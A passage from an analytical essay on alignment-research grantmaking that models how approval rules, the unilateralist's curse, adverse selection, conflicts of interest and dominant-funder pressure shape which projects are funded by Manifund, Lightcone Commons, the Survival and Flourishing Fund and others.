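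Lightcone could make the rule fairer by counting what funders give elsewhere, but it would then have to ask rich people to disclose their private giving and decide which gifts count, and many would refuse to join. Lightcone Commons calls the rule imperfect but good enough and very flexible. That is a reasonable defence for projects that would otherwise have one reluctant funder or none. A funder who pays $100,000 when $75,000 would have been fair is still better off than one who has to pay the full $150,000.

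Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around 22 October 2026. By November the funders had decided their grants, and Lightcone Commons had posted a report of the results on its home page. Public records of a round can be incomplete because funders choose whether to publish their grants, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*. Evaluators can also publish their funding orders, including how much of each recommendation was funded. Published orders would show outsiders which projects several people wanted and which depended on one person's support. The second round's recommendations are due around 22 January 2027.

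## What is gained and lost when one person can approve a grant

On Lightcone Commons, one funder can pay for a project that all the others consider dangerous. A Manifund regrantor can do the same with a smaller budget, whereas at Coefficient Giving two people usually have to agree. These rules affect which mistakes a funder makes, even if the people judging the projects are equally skilled.

### How the approval rule changes the mistakes

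People who choose projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that how an organisation combines its members' judgements affects how often it makes each error.

In an invented example, 30 of every 100 applications are good, and each judge approves 70 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. The table assumes that the judges make their errors independently. If two judges must agree, a good project has a 49 per cent chance of approval (0.7 × 0.7). If either can approve it alone, it is rejected only when both judges reject it, which happens 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

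| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Grants per 100 applications | Share of grants that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 70% | 20% | 21 good, 14 bad | 60% |
| Two who must agree | 49% | 4% | 14.7 good, 2.8 bad | 84% |
| Either of two | 91% | 36% | 27.3 good, 25.2 bad | 52% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 10.4% | 23.5 good, 7.3 bad | 76% |

If either judge can approve a grant, very few good projects go unfunded, but almost half of the grants are bad. Requiring both judges to agree makes most of the grants good, but more than half of the good projects then get nothing.

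The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a good grant does 1 unit of good and a bad grant does c units of harm, including the loss of whatever good the money could have done elsewhere. The next table gives the total for 100 applications.

| Rule | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 19.6 | 7.0 | −21.0 |
| Two who must agree | 14.4 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
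| Either of two | 24.8 | 2.1 | −48.3 |
| Majority of three | 22.8 | 16.2 | 1.7 |

Among these four rules, letting either judge approve is best when the loss from a bad grant is less than about a fifth of the gain from a good one. A majority of three is best from there until the loss is about twice the gain. Above that, requiring both judges to agree is best, but if the loss is more than 5.25 times the gain, funding nothing is better than using any of these rules.

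*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves that a committee should require more approvals when it faces a worse set of projects. If 60 of the 100 applications were good instead of 30, letting either judge approve would stay best until c reached 0.74. A regrantor choosing among former students probably sees better projects than a fund that reads whatever arrives through an open call, and so needs a second opinion less.

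A single judge never comes first in the table, but a majority vote of three takes three times as much reading if every member reads everything, or 300 readings for 100 applications. When two judges must agree, the second needs to read only the 35 applications that the first approved, which brings the total to 135. Sah and Stiglitz therefore include the cost of each evaluation.

With time for 300 readings and a large supply of similar applications, one judge could fund 63 good projects and 42 bad ones. Two judges reading in turn could fund 33 good and 6 bad, and the committee 24 good and 7 bad. The single judge does best if c, the harm from a bad project relative to the benefit from a good one, is below about 0.85. Above that, the two judges do best. The committee's advantage is speed, because its members can all read at the same time.

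### The unilateralist's curse

As more people gain the power to approve grants alone, it becomes more likely that one of them will approve something harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. If each of N people independently has a probability p of approving a harmful project, then:

```
chance that at least one approves = 1 − (1 − p)^N
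```

If 13 regrantors each have a 5 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − 0.95^13, or 49 per cent. The chance rises to 68 per cent with 22 regrantors, the number Manifund counts across all its programmes, and to 87 per cent with 40, roughly the number of people who can approve speculation grants.

This can happen even when, as Bostrom and colleagues assume, everyone wants to do good and is as likely to underestimate a project as to overestimate it. If one approval is enough, the group's most optimistic member decides. In a larger group, that member's judgement is likely to be further from the truth, even though the group's average judgement tends to be more accurate.

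The same arithmetic supports regranting. If each of the 13 regrantors has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing the value of an excellent but very strange project, it has a 49 per cent chance of finding a supporter when each can act alone, and about one chance in a million when seven of them must agree. Manifund points out that large funders sometimes lack information or are wrong about a project. Whether solo approval is worth the risk depends on how often a project with one supporter is a good one that would otherwise go unfunded, how often it is harmful, and how large the benefits and harms are.

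These figures also assume that every regrantor considers the project. If only three do, the chance that at least one approves it falls to 14 per cent for both the harmful project and the excellent one.

Requiring everyone to agree causes the opposite problem, with too few good grants made rather than too many harmful ones. If 13 people can each veto a grant, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a good one, a good project is rejected 49 per cent of the time.

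### Which alignment grants could do harm

Most bad grants just waste money. Linch, who was a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, says in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) that the fund rejected projects mainly because their expected results did not justify the cost. But some alignment projects could do more harm than good.

The most obvious danger is funding research that makes AI more capable without making it much safer. Linch describes an application full of fashionable terms and endorsed by people in the field. After careful reading and discussion, the managers could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on improving AI. Large, formal funds have the same difficulty. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* suggests that some of the UK Alignment Project's research priorities could slip into capabilities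 work, though its writer had seen few of the actual grants.

A grant can also give influence to someone who uses it badly. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on Linch's post, gave as examples a combative, unconvincing person who does public outreach and someone who publishes dangerous information without consulting anyone.

Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund also worried that a clumsy policy project might make AI safety a partisan issue, give officials a poor impression of the field, or discourage a better organisation from starting. Some people with policy experience thought the managers exaggerated these dangers. These critics pointed out that a bad proposal has to get past many other interested parties before it becomes law, and that funders rarely consider the risk of leaving policy debates to others.

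Austin Chen of Manifund replied to Kaufman that the balance depends on how good the best projects are and how harmful the worst ones are. In one of Chen's examples, one project out of 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding them all does a net 600 units of good. Removing the four harmful projects would help only if the chance of also removing the best one was below 40 per cent. In Chen's other example, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding them all does a net 1,000 units of harm.

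Chen believed that the first example was closer to the truth, and that the best projects often look unimpressive at the start. Chen's company, Manifold, had been one of them. The startup programme Y Combinator rejected it before Scott Alexander gave it a grant. But Kaufman noted that investors in a failed company lose only what they put in, so Manifold's success is weak evidence of how much harm a bad alignment grant could do.

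Harm is less worrying when someone can catch it later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later trials test for them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories. On this reasoning, a regrantor can safely pay for a small experiment if a careful person will review the results before anyone publishes them. A grant to release a powerful tool to the public deserves more caution, since nobody can recall the copies.

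### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to talk to the other people who could make the grant. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this takes time, that people may not know who the others are, and that informed people can still disagree. In alignment research, describing a dangerous idea to 12 other regrantors could also spread it.

Regrantors can also raise their own standards without talking to anyone, by asking what a project is probably worth if no one else wants to fund it. In Bostrom and colleagues' worked example, the values of projects vary as much as people's errors in estimating them. If only one person can fund a project, they should approve anything that looks better than nothing, but if four people can, each should approve only projects that look at least one standard deviation better than that. Regrantors must guess how many others could fund the project, and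 the higher standard also excludes some good work.

Another remedy is to let the group decide. In Bostrom and colleagues' simulation with five people, a majority vote did nearly as well as a group that knew each project's true value. Choosing one person in advance to decide also removes the group's bias, even if the choice is arbitrary, such as picking the tallest member. Manifund could assign each applicant to one regrantor and have the others accept that person's decision. The chance of getting a grant would then fall from 49 to 5 per cent for both the harmful project in the earlier example and the excellent one.

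For regranting, a check that looks only for harm would block fewer good projects. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* suggested that a central team screen out clearly bad projects and let individuals choose among the rest. If the screen stopped 80 per cent of harmful projects and 5 per cent of others, the harmful project's chance of being funded would fall from 49 to about 10 per cent, while the excellent one's would fall only to 46 per cent. Manifund's staff defer strongly to regrantors, so their own check may stop far fewer than 80 per cent of harmful projects.

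Adding checkers can undo the benefit. If five experts each independently and wrongly blocked 10 per cent of good policy projects, 41 per cent of those projects would be blocked, compared with 19 per cent if there were two experts. A critic of the Long-Term Future Fund feared that experts with different objections would together block almost everything, but one of the fund's managers answered that it seldom consulted more than one or two.

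*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the whole case for caution, arguing that people who defied the majority have often done valuable work and that society already discourages them enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have made history better overall. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong.

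*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that people already understand the dangers in areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology. That is much less convincing for alignment research, where experienced grantmakers have struggled to tell whether a project would mainly make AI more capable. But the historical argument is a good reason to limit the extra checks to grants that could do lasting harm, so that a regrantor doesn't need anyone's permission to pay a student's rent.

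### When the judges make the same mistakes

Two approvals are strong evidence only if the judges would not have made the same error. In the next table, the judges either always share one opinion, or share one half of the time and form their opinions independently the rest of the time. Each judge is as accurate as before.

| Rule | Share of good grants, independent opinions | Shared half of the time | Always shared |
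|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two who must agree | 84% | 68% | 60% |
| Either of two | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| Majority of three | 76% | 68% | 60% |

If the judges always agree, the extra ones contribute nothing. Shared opinions also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If the 13 regrantors share one opinion half the time, the chance that the harmful project is funded falls from 49 to 27 per cent, but the chance that the excellent, strange project is funded falls just as much.

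Judges can make the same mistakes because they trained in the same places, read the same arguments, admire the same people or were chosen according to one person's taste. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. One organisation chooses all of Manifund's regrantors, so if it misjudges what makes a good grantmaker, it may repeat that mistake in every budget it gives out.

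It therefore makes sense to choose grantmakers with different blind spots, as another commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* proposed, for example by recruiting from different countries and academic fields. A donor learns more when a theorist and an engineer who usually disagree both like a project than when two former colleagues approve it. But if each member of a varied group can approve grants alone, the group will also back a wider range of harmful projects, so variety is safest when a grant needs more than one approval or has to pass a check for harm.

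### When there is too little money for every approved project

The number of projects approved varies by rule, from about 17 in 100 when both judges must agree to 52 when either can approve. Suppose a fund can afford only 15 grants of equal size and picks them at random from the approved projects. On average, it would fund 12.6 good projects if both judges had to agree, 11.5 with a majority of three, 9 with one judge and 7.8 if either of two could approve.

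With enough money for 30 grants, a majority vote would do best, funding about 23 good projects. Two judges who had to agree would run out of projects they both liked and leave much of the money unspent. A funder can therefore loosen its approval rule as its budget grows, provided that a bad grant does little harm beyond wasting the money.

A small budget limits how much money a regrantor can waste, but it doesn't always limit how much harm the money can do. A regrantor with $50,000 could pay a researcher to write up and publish a dangerous technique, even though that sum wouldn't pay for a large AI model.

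### Rejected applicants go to other funders

Rejected applicants can apply to another funder, so even if every funder uses strict rules, the field as a whole works like the "either of two" example, but with more than two chances. The next table follows the original 100 applications through three funders, each with one judge. Everyone rejected by one funder applies to the next, which doesn't know about the rejection.

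| Funder | Good applications received | Bad applications received | Share of its grants that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 70 | 60% |
| Second | 9 | 56 | 36% |
| Third | 2.7 | 44.8 | 17% |

The third funder judges as well as the first, but most of its grants are bad because the earlier funders have taken nearly all the good projects, a problem called adverse selection. Linch lists anonymised cases in which this may have happened, including applicants whose earlier grants had produced no results or whose work an expert considered much less original than they claimed. Other funders later supported many of the projects on the list. Some donors said they had funded a project because they were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would fund it, when the fund had already turned it down.

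Earlier rejections are not always right. Linch was looking into some minor concerns about an applicant when another funder made the grant, apparently without the same checks. Linch later became fairly sure that none of the concerns had been justified. A new funder can't easily tell whether others saw a project at all or, if they rejected it, whether their reason was good, bad or irrelevant to the new funder.

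A strict funder also has little power to stop a harmful project if the applicant can go to another funder. If one regrantor has a 20 per cent chance of approving a bad project, and a committee of two that must agree has a 4 per cent chance, an applicant who tries both succeeds 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with the regrantor alone. The committee's caution protects only its own money. For this reason, a commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* wanted funders to tell applicants when they think a project could do harm, and offer them a conversation with someone who could dissuade them or help make the work safer. That takes staff time, but it can influence applicants who would otherwise find the money elsewhere.

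### When funders learn from one another

Funders could avoid much of this adverse selection by sharing what they know. In the comments on Linch's post, Scott Alexander suggested a private channel where grantmakers could ask about an applicant. Linch replied that something similar was being prepared. The Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been sharing information for about a year, but privacy rules made this difficult for most applications.

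Each enquiry also delays the answer to the applicant. Chen thought the checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, and said Manifund had consulted other funders on two of its first 20 or so. Funders that work in rounds can check 40 applicants with another funder at once, whereas a regrantor has to interrupt someone for each applicant.

If funders share only their verdicts, later judges may stop using their own judgement. In the example of the original 100 applications, if a bad grant does as much harm as a good one does good, a judge should fund a project only if it is more likely good than bad. If the first judge publicly rejects a project and the second likes it, the chance that it is good is 36 per cent, so the second judge should reject it too. The third judge knows that the second would have rejected it either way, and so learns nothing from the second rejection. A third judge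 who likes the project is therefore in the same position as the second and also rejects it.

Economists call this an information cascade. The next table compares 13 regrantors who don't see anyone else's verdict, 13 who reason this way and see every rejection, and a vote in which all 13 read every application.

| How the 13 regrantors decide | Good projects funded, of 30 | Bad projects funded, of 70 |
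|---|---|---|
| Alone, without knowing of rejections | 30 | 66 |
| Alone, after seeing every rejection | 21 | 14 |
| Majority vote | 28 | 0.5 |

Publishing rejections prevents most of the bad grants, but the 13 regrantors together then do no better than one judge. A vote does far better because it uses all 13 opinions, though it requires 1,300 readings. Its success also depends on the regrantors making their errors independently.

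Linch gave the risk of cascades as one reason the Long-Term Future Fund did not publish its rejections. Linch proposed that funders tell one another things the others could not easily find out, such as the quality of unpublished work, serious concerns about someone's character or a specialist's view of a technical claim, but not whether an application had met their standard. Each funder would then judge the project itself, with better information.

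One commenter objected that private warnings can harm applicants who never learn what others have said about them. The commenter wanted funders to announce serious misconduct publicly and, in most other cases, to decide independently. That would be fairer to applicants, but funders would lose useful evidence that falls short of proof. Funders could make private warnings fairer by asking applicants about a concern before passing it on.

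Published approvals can also lead other funders to follow. Manifund believes that early public comments by Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's recommenders had good reason to consider two knowledgeable people's views. But a later funder who counts Hubinger, Kidd and the recommenders as three separate endorsements may be counting the same opinion more than once.

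### Where the existing arrangements fit

Few grantmakers decide by simple majority vote. The managers of one fund for research on preventing extreme future suffering do, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*. The table matches the main arrangements to the rules above.

| Arrangement | Whose approval a grant needs | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | The investigator and usually one other person | Two who must agree, reading in turn |
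| Long-Term Future Fund, until 2026 | Managers whose average score passes a threshold | Committee |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | More than half of the managers | Majority |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | JueYan Zhang | One judge |
| Manifund | Any regrantor, with a staff check | Any one of many, with a rarely used veto |
| Speculation grants | Any speculator | Any one of many |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round | Usually a speculator, then at least one recommender | Any one of many, twice |
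| Lightcone Commons | Any funder | Any one of many, with no veto |
| Alignment Project | An expert panel, or a partner using its own criteria | Committee, or any one funder |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two stages protect it from backing harmful projects less than they may seem to. If each speculator and recommender independently had a 5 per cent chance of backing a harmful project, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 40 speculators backed it and a 46 per cent chance that at least one of 12 recommenders then did too, so it would pass both stages about 40 per cent of the time. The real chance should be lower, because many speculators will never study the project and the recommenders discuss their choices. Tallinn can also change the final grants, but by then the project may already have spent its speculation grant.

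## Personal ties, conflicts of interest and dependence on a few funders

The people who choose alignment grants often know one another, and many of them run organisations that need grants themselves. The table lists six of these people with the amounts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for their organisations in 2025. The names of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers come from *July 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021).

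| Person | Roles in choosing grants | Organisation | Recommended for it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon | Recommenders in 2025; Soares is also a speculator | MIRI | $1,607,000 |
| Oliver Habryka | Long-Term Future Fund manager, recommender in 2021, speculator, head of Lightcone Commons | Lightcone | $1,311,000 |
| Adam Gleave | Long-Term Future Fund manager, Manifund regrantor | FAR.AI | $919,000 |
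| Ryan Kidd | Manifund regrantor | MATS | $289,000 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Manifund regrantor | Center for AI Safety | $289,000 |

These recommendations came to $4.4 million, or 13 per cent of the round. This means that many grantmakers depend on other grantmakers for their own budgets. It isn't evidence of favouritism, since several of these people had no known part in the 2025 decisions and the conflict rules would normally have kept Soares and Bourgon from funding MIRI.

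FAR.AI receives grants, advises on other groups' grants and runs a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to *Grantmaking*, its page on the programme, FAR.AI considers only people nominated by an established expert because it has too few evaluators to consider others. Lightcone runs a funding platform and was due to receive and administer about $1.2 million for four other projects on the 2025 list.

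Some grantees also become grantmakers. Jesse Hoogland ran Timaeus when Manifund's regrantors first funded it, and later co-founded Resolution, which has its own regranting budget. Manifund would now like Hoogland to become one of its regrantors too.

### Why the same names recur

People who can judge a plan for alignment research have usually done such research or managed people who do. They are few, and many live on grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, many of its staff have close ties to groups that benefit from its money, and those ties give them useful knowledge as well as conflicts.

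Knowing applicants personally also saves time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in the second round of 2021, wrote afterwards that nobody in the group had time to evaluate every reasonable applicant properly, so they relied on impressions they already had. If a recommender knew an applicant, or knew someone who did, this answered questions that would otherwise have taken a long time to settle. Applicants whom nobody knew were at a disadvantage, even if there was nothing wrong with their projects.

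Friendships between grantmakers create another risk, which conflict-of-interest rules can easily miss. Suppose two recommenders each run a research group. Neither may fund their own group, but each can give $200,000 to the other's. This can happen without any agreement, because people tend to think well of those who have supported them. An outsider could not tell from the published grants whether they came from this goodwill or from honest admiration for each other's work.

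### Recusal, disclosure and outside opinions

In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders voted to bar Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone because of a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz wasn't sure this was necessary and believes it cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. Under the fund's S-process, one enthusiastic supporter can be enough to secure a grant, so an organisation loses a lot when its most likely supporter is barred. Mowshowitz therefore advised applicants to associate with insiders, but not so closely that it creates a clear conflict.

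The Long-Term Future Fund had only a handful of managers, so it could not exclude them often. Its draft policy required managers to withdraw if they were in a romantic or sexual relationship with an applicant, or had been within the past year. Relatively few other ties would prevent a grant or force a manager to withdraw completely, but the fund promised to disclose relevant ones when it recommended a grant. One commenter objected that a manager who had withdrawn could still persuade colleagues to make the grant, whereas a US Supreme Court judge who withdraws takes no part in the debate or the vote. But the manager with the conflict may be the only one who understands the project, and colleagues who refuse to take that manager's word may miss some of the best grants.

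Coefficient Giving has enough staff to be stricter. Its investigators keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that could overlap with their grants, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the other approvers about the tie, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant. Staff must disclose gifts worth more than $50 and need permission before accepting outside pay. Coefficient Giving also discourages them from joining grantees' boards, because board members owe the organisation loyalty and confidentiality.

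Those disclosures go to colleagues and lawyers, while Manifund relies more on readers of its published grants to point out ties that a regrantor failed to mention. Public disclosure works best for prominent people whose connections readers already know, and would be less likely to expose a regrantor's friendship with an unknown student.

Avoiding conflicts of interest altogether can also mean turning down good projects. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which covers Scott Alexander's grant programme, reports 42 grants from 654 applications and lists complicated conflicts of interest among the reasons some great ideas went unfunded. Alexander had also been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, and such conflicts will arise more often when one person has several grantmaking roles.

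Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it added another kind of check by inviting organisations it had funded or worked with to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants, according to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Nine took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The first three were recommended for grants totalling almost $2 million in 2025, so some of the advisers may have been competing for money with the projects they judged.

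The panel has no vote, although the company wrongly told speculators and recommenders in early messages that the panel could veto grants. Speculators and recommenders typically learn how many opinions were positive or negative, but only the company's staff and the funders see who gave which answer. This confidentiality lets organisations speak freely, but an applicant who doesn't know that a competitor objected can't answer the objection or question the motive.

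### Grantmakers with a stake in AI companies

The best-documented tie between a funder and an AI company dates from 2017. When Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and shared a house with its leader, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

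Coefficient Giving now forbids its staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list, or to trade on confidential information. The published summary of its policy covers staff but does not mention the donors they advise. One of those donors, Moskovitz, has invested in Anthropic. A donor with such an investment could lose money from strict oversight of AI companies, even if he sincerely wants it.

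Several Manifund regrantors work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez lead teams at Anthropic, Joel Becker has moved there, and Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind. They can judge technical work that few outsiders understand, and a grant to study how language models work internally is unlikely to hurt their employers. The conflict of interest is greater when the applicant tests a company's models or campaigns for regulation. For example, a regrantor who owned $5 million in company shares would lose $50,000 if a campaign lowered the company's value by 1 per cent, a loss equal to half of a $100,000 regranting budget.

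Employees of AI companies sometimes fund scrutiny of their own industry. Hubinger, for example, made an early grant to Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. But Manifund's site shows only the grants that regrantors make. If an employee quietly passes over every critic of the company, there is nothing to disclose and no decision to withdraw from. A funder can reduce this problem by also giving budgets to people with no ties to the companies. OpenAI went further when it gave money to the Alignment Project and let others choose the projects.

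### Shared applications and second chances

Funders have long asked one another about applicants in private, and they now also share whole applications. Lightcone Commons copied recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a platform that opened a $1 million round in the summer of 2026. It then emailed the applicants to explain how to edit the copies.

*We're building grantmaking.ai* argues for a shared record because every funder separately works out who is doing what in the field, and every applicant gives each funder the same information. A shared record saves both sides time and can help a newcomer who has heard of only one funder reach several others.

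Applicants' control over their information varies. Open Philanthropy, as it was then named, promised in *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team* to show applications to other funders only with the applicant's consent. Applicants could also ask it to keep details from its outside advisers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form it has since replaced, let any evaluator the fund enlisted read an application, in that round or any later one, and let the fund share applications with other funders. On grantmaking.ai, most of each application is public, though applicants can hide some sensitive details.

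Applying publicly is riskier for some applicants than others. If a researcher at an AI company publicly applies for a grant to leave and study the company's failures, their employer may learn of the plan before anyone has offered funding. An organisation that already publishes its plans and accounts risks little from a public application.

If funders share their assessments, applicants can also lose an independent second chance, because a later funder may adopt the first one's verdict. Funders want to share because doing so also denies bad projects extra chances.

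New platforms sometimes rely on existing grantmakers to judge applications. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026), the reviewers for that round were Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch. All three had been Manifund regrantors, so an applicant they had passed over there would have the same people reviewing them again. The organisers considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the other two to keep their first opinions independent, but decided against it for that round. Manifund has tried harder to keep its own programme separate from Lightcone's, and its list of possible regrantors for 2026 has little overlap with Lightcone's evaluators.

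Lightcone plans to show evaluators the comments that others made about an organisation in earlier rounds, if the commenters made them widely visible. An applicant who has fixed a problem may then have to overcome an old complaint about it. But if evaluators don't know an applicant's history, an organisation that wasted its last grant may look as good as one that used it well. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a recommender in the 2026 round, complains that nobody at the Survival and Flourishing Fund is responsible for following applicants from year to year, and that recommenders lack information that professional grantmakers have.

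The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns applicants that their reputation may suffer if the round's evaluators think poorly of an early "speculation grant" they received, though it may improve if the evaluators think well of it. A project with a weak case therefore takes a small risk by accepting early money, but few organisations that need to pay salaries next month will turn it down.

### What the S-process rewarded in 2021

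After the 2021 round, which allocated $9.6 million, Mowshowitz published ten pieces of advice for applicants. The advice described what would bring in money, and he stressed that it was not what anyone would want applicants to do.

The advice included asking for a lot of money and having a believable plan for spending it, since the S-process favours projects with bigger plans. An organisation that received a large grant was then under pressure to spend it, since funders might give less to a group that still had money left. Mowshowitz saw strong incentives for organisations to grow beyond what they needed or could manage well, and few to stay small or close when their work was finished.

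Mowshowitz also advised applicants to tell a familiar story about how they would do good, and to avoid associations that made people uncomfortable. Modest, visible successes made a group look competent, while a group that had tried several ambitious ideas and failed had less to show, even if those ideas had been worth trying. More than half of the money went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible. The fund had no formal connection with the movement, but most of the recommenders thought in similar terms.

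This is one participant's account of one round, and it is better evidence of what recommenders rewarded than of how applicants responded. Mowshowitz is a critic of effective altruism, but he praised the other recommenders as serious and cooperative. One organisation received less money than it otherwise would have because it had not corrected a faulty calculation of its own impact after someone pointed out the problem.

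Money was also much scarcer by 2026, which should favor an odd project with one devoted supporter over a safe one that everybody finds acceptable. But there were about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. One recommender probably read none of them in full, and reports in *SFF is very suboptimal* that recommenders often used AI summaries. A familiar name is likely to help an applicant even more in these conditions.

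The same recommender thinks the long application form wastes applicants' time and deters promising projects. The fund's staff replied that a shorter form would increase the number of careless applications, which would take attention away from careful ones. Both effects are plausible, but a long form is easiest for established organisations that have someone to write their applications.

### Pressure from a dominant funder

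Grantees may become cautious about displeasing a large funder even if it never threatens them. For example, a policy group might get $1.5 million a year from one foundation and $50,000 from a small donor, and want to publish a statement that either might dislike. If the group thinks each has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing its support, the expected loss is $75,000 a year from the foundation, 30 times the $2,500 from the donor.

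Habryka argued in 2024 that this was happening throughout the field. In Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy favoured people who would not embarrass it, say controversial things or upset its allies. It never told grantees to behave this way, but those who failed to infer it received less and less money. Habryka also believed that its policy work leaned left because of Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, and that groups that started work in certain areas risked losing support for everything else they did. Habryka said several of the foundation's staff had confirmed this last point.

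Another critic, who was more comfortable with political caution, described pressure to check with others before speaking and accused Open Philanthropy of trying to block some efforts to explain AI risks to policymakers. The critic acknowledged that some of this gatekeeping might have prevented harm. A foundation that stops an inexperienced group from lobbying officials may be protecting the field, its own reputation or both, and it is difficult to tell which.

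Habryka had first-hand knowledge but was not neutral, since Lightcone was among the groups that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. Habryka also declined to name the organisations behind some of the private stories. One reader disputed the charge of political bias by citing the Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy funded and which placed people with both Democrats and Republicans in Congress. Habryka accepted that the foundation funded bipartisan work, but expected Horizon to be in trouble if the public came to associate it with the right.

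Later events support parts of both positions. Good Ventures had withdrawn from whole areas, and its decision in 2025 to consider more right-of-centre policy work suggests that its earlier limits were real. Habryka had guessed, with little confidence, that Redwood Research could no longer get the foundation's money, but in 2026 the foundation's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. Moskovitz also agreed to give money through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka runs. Habryka evidently kept some access to the money of the field's largest donor after publicly criticising that donor, though few grantees are as well known or have as many other supporters.

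Self-censorship by grantees is the hardest part of the claim to check. If an organisation drops a project or softens a report before anyone outside sees it, researchers have no refusal to count. Grantees are the best sources on whether this happens, but they also have the most to lose by talking about it.

People and groups that Open Philanthropy is unlikely to fund can seek money from a second large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 it recommended a total of $3.3 million for four recipients that Habryka had listed as unable, or very unlikely, to get Open Philanthropy's support: MIRI, Lightcone, the researcher John Wentworth and FABRIC, which runs educational camps. Of this, $2 million depended on matching donations from others.

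Money from independent funders is scarce, and groups trying to avoid conflicts of interest can take much of it. Habryka noted that the Alignment Research Center and METR had tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money for this reason, and so took a large share of what other donors gave. That left less for groups that Open Philanthropy would not fund.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes grants, introduced rules partly meant to stop advocacy from taking a large share of the money. *SFF is very suboptimal* calls the rules confusing and argues that they could exclude good grants. An advocacy group that had turned to Tallinn because Coefficient Giving would not support it could now find it harder to get money from either of the field's main funders.

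## Evidence on whether grantmakers choose well

To tell whether a committee or a group of regrantors makes better grants, a donor would need to compare what each funded project achieved with what the rejected applicants could have done with the same money.

Alignment research has no agreed measure of success. A widely cited paper may turn out not to help with more capable systems, and a failed experiment that saves other researchers a year may never be published. Ordinary science has the same problem. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that there is no accepted standard for checking reviewers' scores, and that some researchers object to using citations because citations don't capture novelty and rigour. Results also take years to appear. By the time an eight-month project has influenced anyone, the fund that paid for it may have new managers or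 have closed.

Information about rejected projects is even scarcer. A fund whose projects succeed 60 per cent of the time has chosen well if the applicants it rejected would have succeeded 20 per cent of the time with the same money. If they would also have succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the fund did no better than choosing at random. American science agencies have tried to avoid releasing information about unsuccessful applications, so several studies cover only funded ones.

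### How Manifund turned $143,000 into $7.6 million

Manifund now values its regrantors' early support for Timaeus at $7.6 million, and argues that this alone would more than cover its entire $5.2 million regranting budget to date. To reach that value, it divides Timaeus's assumed $32 million share of Resolution's grant by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives about 53, and multiplies the regrantors' $143,000 by that number.

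Four regrantors funded Timaeus in August 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later that year. Manifund treats these grants as one investment round and assumes that Timaeus in effect sold the same share of itself every year. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund cautiously gives Timaeus 20 per cent of the credit for the grant because Geoffrey Irving may deserve much of it.

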